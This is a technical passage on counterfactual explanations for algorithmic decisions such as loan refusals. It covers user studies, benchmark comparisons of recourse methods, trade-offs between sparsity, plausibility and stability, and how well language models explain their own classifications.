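*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports the sharpest contrast. Participants played career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had refused an internship. They read the refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, to get the student accepted as early as possible. Some letters gave a counterfactual, while others gave reason codes, a list of the features that had most influenced the decision. Participants also had a course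 timetable, which the algorithm did not take into account. In some cases the timetable made the courses in the counterfactual slow to complete.

Students were accepted at similar rates whether their counsellors had counterfactuals or reason codes. When the timetable was awkward, though, students whose counsellors had a counterfactual were accepted later. Most counsellors with counterfactuals focused on getting the student accepted and thought less about how soon. In a second experiment, adding the size of each feature's influence to the reason codes did not significantly improve the results. In a third, Upadhyay and colleagues gave counsellors two counterfactuals instead of one. More students were accepted than with reason codes, but they were still accepted later when the timetable was awkward.

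The task was invented, and the counsellors were not planning their own lives. But the difficulty it models is real, because no lender knows everything that affects what an applicant can do. The applicant whose employer never pays more than £35,000 learns nothing useful from "an income of £44,000", but might start paying off debt after reading "your income is too low and your debt is too high". *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews earlier work and similarly reports that people generally see counterfactuals as easier to act on than lists of important features, but that a counterfactual unsuited to the person may be worse than a list.

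Participants in all three of Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments liked reason codes least, but reason codes got students accepted soonest when the timetable was awkward. An employer that chose its refusal letters by asking applicants which kind they preferred would therefore have dropped reason codes.

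## How the goals conflict

The rejected applicant's nearest counterfactual, an income of £44,000, changes only one feature. But it is fragile because it lies on the decision boundary, and it may not resemble real records. Fixing either weakness makes the counterfactual worse in another way.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that debt falls as income rises, with the usual debt equal to 16 − income / 5, and that time in the job is unrelated to both. The applicant's debt of 10 is usual for an income of 30. The "debt gap" in the table is how far a counterfactual's debt is from the usual debt at its income.

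| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance | Debt gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 30 |
| Income 40, debt 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Income 51 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 37 |
| Income 45, debt 7 | 2 | 2.25 | 0 | 37 |
| 9 years in the job | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 37 |

Raising income alone creates a debt gap of £1,000 for every extra £5,000 of pay. Paying off debt as well closes the gap but requires a second change. Reaching a score of 37 protects the applicant if the lender tightens its rule, but adds at least 0.7 to the distance. If only income changes, reaching that score also widens the debt gap from 2.8 to 4.2, so the more stable counterfactual is less plausible.

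The counterfactual with nine years in the job is sparse, plausible and stable, because time in the job varies independently of pay and debt. But it is by far the most distant of the five counterfactuals, and the applicant would have to wait seven years to reach it.

### Few changes or a realistic record

The same conflict appears in real data, though not everywhere. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four datasets, using at most 50 people with an unfavourable decision in each setting. It measured plausibility by the average distance from a counterfactual to the five nearest training records.

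The table gives some of their results for linear classifiers on credit default data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. CoGS is a search method from *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022). CFVAE uses a generative network, and CVAS and ROAR search for counterfactuals that survive changes to the classifier.

| Method | Credit: features changed | Credit: distance to real records | COMPAS: features changed | COMPAS: distance to real records |
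|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 1.0 | 0.335 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| CVAS | 1.0 | 0.361 | 1.0 | 0.059 |
| FACE | 5.9 | 0.112 | 1.0 | 0.046 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 7.7 | 0.170 | 1.0 | 0.027 |
| CFVAE | 12.8 | 0.026 | 3.9 | 0.003 |
| ROAR | 20.0 | 0.522 | 7.0 | 0.430 |

On the credit data, CFVAE's counterfactuals are much closer to real records than CoGS's, but they change nearly 13 features instead of one and are more than six times as far from the person's original record. The five methods that come closest to real records all change more than five features on average.

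Sparsity and plausibility mostly don't conflict on COMPAS. Ahmed and colleagues write that high sparsity often reduces plausibility, but their COMPAS results for the linear classifier show the opposite. Of the twelve methods that changed exactly one feature, eleven produced counterfactuals within 0.073 of real records. The four methods that changed all seven features produced counterfactuals at least 0.123 away. This is probably because COMPAS has only seven columns after encoding, compared with 20 for the credit data, so changing one value often produces a record identical to another person's.

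Changing more columns makes a counterfactual more plausible only when the method moves it toward real records. On the credit data, ROAR changed all 20 columns, yet its counterfactuals were farther from real records than those CoGS produced by changing one.

Small differences between the methods mean little, because most of the results come from a single run. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS comparison with four random samples of people, CFVAE found valid counterfactuals for a neural network 77% of the time on average, compared with 38% in the main comparison. They nevertheless described the variation as minor.

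Meeting these goals can also take a lot of computing time. Feature Tweak, a method for collections of decision trees, changed 2.8 features on the credit data, came within 0.153 of real records and always found a valid answer, but it took more than 11 hours for at most 50 people. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table because the classifier was different, but they suggest that some of the conflict comes from searches that stop early.

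### Turning a nine into a four

The conflict is easy to see in images. In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024) altered a handwritten 9 until a classifier labelled it 4. The result resembled an adversarial example when they asked only for few changed pixels, and looked unrealistic when they asked only for plausibility. Plausibility alone may fail because the method relies on an estimate of how common similar images are in the data, and an image can score well on that estimate without looking like a digit. When they asked for both, a small change produced an image that looked like a 4.

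The method repeats two steps. It first adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce a sum of distance, prediction error and implausibility. It then keeps the most important changes, up to a fixed number, and restores the other pixels. In a larger test, the limit was 25 of the 784 pixels. The alternative to a fixed limit was an L1 penalty.

| Control on sparsity | Pixels changed | Local outlier factor | Distance (L2) |
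|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 25 | 25 | 1.21 | 6.74 |
| L1 penalty | 115 | 1.47 | 8.07 |

The limit found a counterfactual that was sparser, nearer and more plausible than the one the L1 penalty found. But when Sadiku and colleagues used a different estimate of plausibility, a penalty that changed 81 pixels gave a better outlier factor (1.20) than the limit of 25 pixels (1.30).

On house prices, limiting the number of changes increased the distance between the original input and the counterfactual. With a linear classifier and one change allowed, the average distance was between 2.5 and 3.1, compared with 1.6 for a competing method that averaged 1.13 changes. The counterfactuals in this test are also less sparse than they appear, because the researchers first replaced the original features with eight mixtures of them, and changing one mixture can alter every entry in a real record.

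### Stability and the features that must stay the same

ROAR changed every encoded column on all four datasets (7 for COMPAS, 20 for credit, 21 for house prices and 51 for the Adult income data). Ahmed and colleagues had declared some features immutable, including sex and age for Adult, and race, sex and age group for COMPAS. In their discussion, however, they call all seven COMPAS features actionable, which contradicts this. If the counts cover every column that the classifier uses, as the description of the datasets implies, ROAR changed features that were declared immutable.

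Even without that problem, these counterfactuals can't describe real people. Adult contains one-hot features such as marital status, and a real change of status alters at most two of that feature's columns. For the linear classifier, ROAR changes all 51 columns, yet the average L2 distance is only 0.24, while one complete switch of category has a distance of 1.41. Most of the changes must therefore be small fractions of a category, like the race value of 0.3 in the law-school experiment.

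Stability doesn't seem to require so many changes. CVAS changed one feature on each of the four datasets, and its counterfactuals were about as stable as ROAR's in a separate test with neural networks. In that test, the researchers computed counterfactuals for a network trained on the German credit data, then checked them on a network trained on a version called South German credit.

| Method | Valid for the first network | Valid for both |
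|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% |
| T:Rex | 100% | 70% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% |

Ahmed and colleagues treat the second dataset as future data, but according to Virgolin and Fracaros, it corrects inconsistencies in the first. The test therefore shows what happens when a lender corrects its records, and new customers might behave differently. LARR's perfect result also didn't carry over to COMPAS, where it found no valid counterfactual for a neural network.

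Stability can also fail because of the person's circumstances, such as when a pay rise is smaller than promised or an unexpected bill adds to the debt. Virgolin and Fracaros use sparsity to make this kind of stability easier to assess. A sparse explanation divides the features into a few to change and many to keep, and such setbacks affect the two groups differently.

A setback in a feature that the person is already changing is easy to handle. If the applicant gets a rise to £42,000 instead of £44,000, the remedy is another £2,000. A program can therefore add the cost of the worst likely setback to the distance, without running the classifier on any further inputs. Suppose a pay rise may fall short by £5,000 and a debt repayment by £400:

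- Income 44: 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9
- Debt 3: 1.75 + 0.1 = 1.85

Paying off debt is now the better plan, although an income of 44 is the nearer counterfactual.

A setback in a feature that should stay the same is harder to deal with. If the applicant's employer closes, the 2 years in the job fall to 0, and no extra effort can restore them at once. Testing only the worst case isn't enough, because a complicated classifier might accept a large change and reject a smaller one. Virgolin and Fracaros instead try 64 random variations and count how many keep the desired class. This takes longer and is less reliable, and on one credit dataset it hardly helped. Sparsity can therefore make an explanation less stable, because changing fewer features means that more of them must stay as they are.

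In their experiments on five datasets, explanations that ignored such misfortunes often ended up taking five to ten times as much effort as planned, and sometimes over 100 times as much on the income data. Explanations that allowed for them took one to seven times as much effort as the original plan when nothing went wrong. These figures assume that features vary independently. If debt falls as pay rises, a smaller pay rise than planned also leaves a larger debt, so one misfortune affects both groups of features.

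### Language models explaining their own decisions

A language model that explains its own classification usually writes a counterfactual directly, without a search. The 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues described earlier found that the models' changes were either much larger than needed or too small to alter the decision. On average, the seven models gave the nearest counterfactual 2.9% of the time when they were not asked for the smallest change and 14.9% of the time when they were. Even when asked, no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

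On house prices, all of Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals were valid at first, but they overshot the nearest valid one by 14% of the dataset's span. When asked for the smallest change, the model overshot by only 3%, but just 15% of its counterfactuals were valid. The trade-off was much the same with twenty rewordings of the request and with three other measures of distance.

This conflict is different from the ones above, because nothing about the data forces it. A nearest valid counterfactual existed in every case. Mayne and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the models' failure to find it:

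- **Unstable decisions.** They reworded the income task 50 times for Llama. Of the counterfactuals that had failed originally, 91% failed under every wording, so shifting decisions explain little.
- **Trouble with distances.** Asked which of four houses was nearest to a given one, OpenAI's o3 was right every time. Some other models managed only 58% to 72%, so this may be part of the reason for them.
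- **Failure to predict their own decisions.** In 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never considered whether it would itself decide differently. It wrote as if some other model had made the prediction.

Instructing DeepSeek to make such predictions step by step raised its validity only from 21% to 23%, and the predictions were often wrong. An earlier paper, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), similarly found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

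The 2026 experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues, in which larger models did better, also compared ways of prompting the models. Keeping the original classification in the conversation gave the highest share of valid counterfactuals in 12 of 20 settings. Asking the model to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the decision. An explanation can therefore look better to a human reader while describing the model less accurately. Both experiments used models released by early 2025, so newer models may well do better.

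More recent work tries to improve models' predictions about themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on the results of experiments with altered prompts, and both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models on the same kind of question and checked whether their explanations matched their behaviour after training or that of the original model. But predicting the effect of a given change is easier than finding the smallest change that alters the answer, which may require many predictions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a test of the harder task, in which the model proposes a minimal edit and a program runs the model on the edited prompt.

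A simpler remedy is to let the model run a copy of itself on the altered input. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different case, so it gives them this access. A lender that used a language model could do the same, then search for a nearer counterfactual as it would with any other classifier.

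### Weights, limits and choices

When the goals conflict, someone has to decide how much each one matters. In a weighted sum, that decision is expressed as numerical weights, and small differences in the weights can change the explanation. For example, the lender might start with the distance, add 0.5 for each changed feature, and add a penalty for each £1,000 of debt gap.

| Charge per £1,000 of debt gap | Total for income 44 | Total for income 40, debt 8 |
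|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

With the lower penalty, the lender would tell the applicant to earn £44,000. With the higher one, it would recommend earning £40,000 and having a smaller debt. Sadiku and colleagues used a program to try weights for sparsity and plausibility from 0.001 to 1,000, separately for each case. This finds weights that do well on the chosen measures, but two applicants may get explanations based on different priorities.

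A lender that multiplies the goals together still has to choose how much weight each one gets. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) scores each counterfactual for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, raises each score to a chosen power and multiplies the results. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, with the powers as the weights. In the paper's experiments on the Adult data, a higher power for plausibility gave counterfactuals that were more plausible but farther from the person.

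One advantage of multiplying the scores is that a zero for any goal rules a counterfactual out. But the validity score in *CounterFlowNet* falls to zero only when the classifier is almost certain of the original class. An input with a 60% probability of rejection and a 40% probability of approval still scores nearly 0.8. Furman and colleagues therefore discard invalid counterfactuals in a separate step.

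With hard limits, the lender doesn't have to set exchange rates between the goals. It might require one change at most, a score of at least 37 and a debt gap of at most 3. If only income changed, it would have to reach 51, which makes the gap too large. If only debt changed, the applicant would score 36 even with no debt. The only single change left is to reach nine years in the job. If the applicant can't wait that long, no counterfactual meets all the limits, and the lender knows that it must relax one of them. A weighted sum would have returned an answer without revealing the problem.

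*CounterFlowNet* combines limits with weights. It builds a counterfactual one change at a time and removes forbidden changes from the options at each step, so its counterfactuals always obey the limits. But when Furman and colleagues fixed sex, race, native country and marital status in the Adult data, and did not let age or education fall, the average change in the numerical features rose from 0.22 to 0.28 and validity fell from 99% to 97%.

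Validity and domain rules should be hard constraints. Distance and sparsity are matters of degree, and the best balance between them depends on the person.

A lender can let the applicant choose that balance by offering several counterfactuals. One way to select them is to drop a counterfactual only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Those that remain form the Pareto front. All five counterfactuals in the first table of this section are on the front. So is an income of £1 million with nothing else changed, because no other single change gives so high a score at a smaller distance. The lender therefore also has to cap the margin at a sensible level.

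Variety can conflict with proximity too. Ahmed and colleagues compared four methods that return up to five answers each, using a neural network and the German credit data. DiCE's answers were the most varied, averaging 1.07 apart, but also the farthest from the person, at 1.10. Leofante and Potyka's method gave answers that were only 0.26 apart but just 0.23 from the person. With a linear classifier, the most varied answers were also the nearest, though only 38% of that method's answers were valid.

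A useful list for the rejected applicant could have just three options: an income of £44,000, an income of £40,000 with a debt of £8,000, or nine years in the job. The lender should add that the first two only just meet the present cut-off. The applicant can then decide whether they would rather change their debt as well or earn another £4,000, since a distance formula can't settle that for them.
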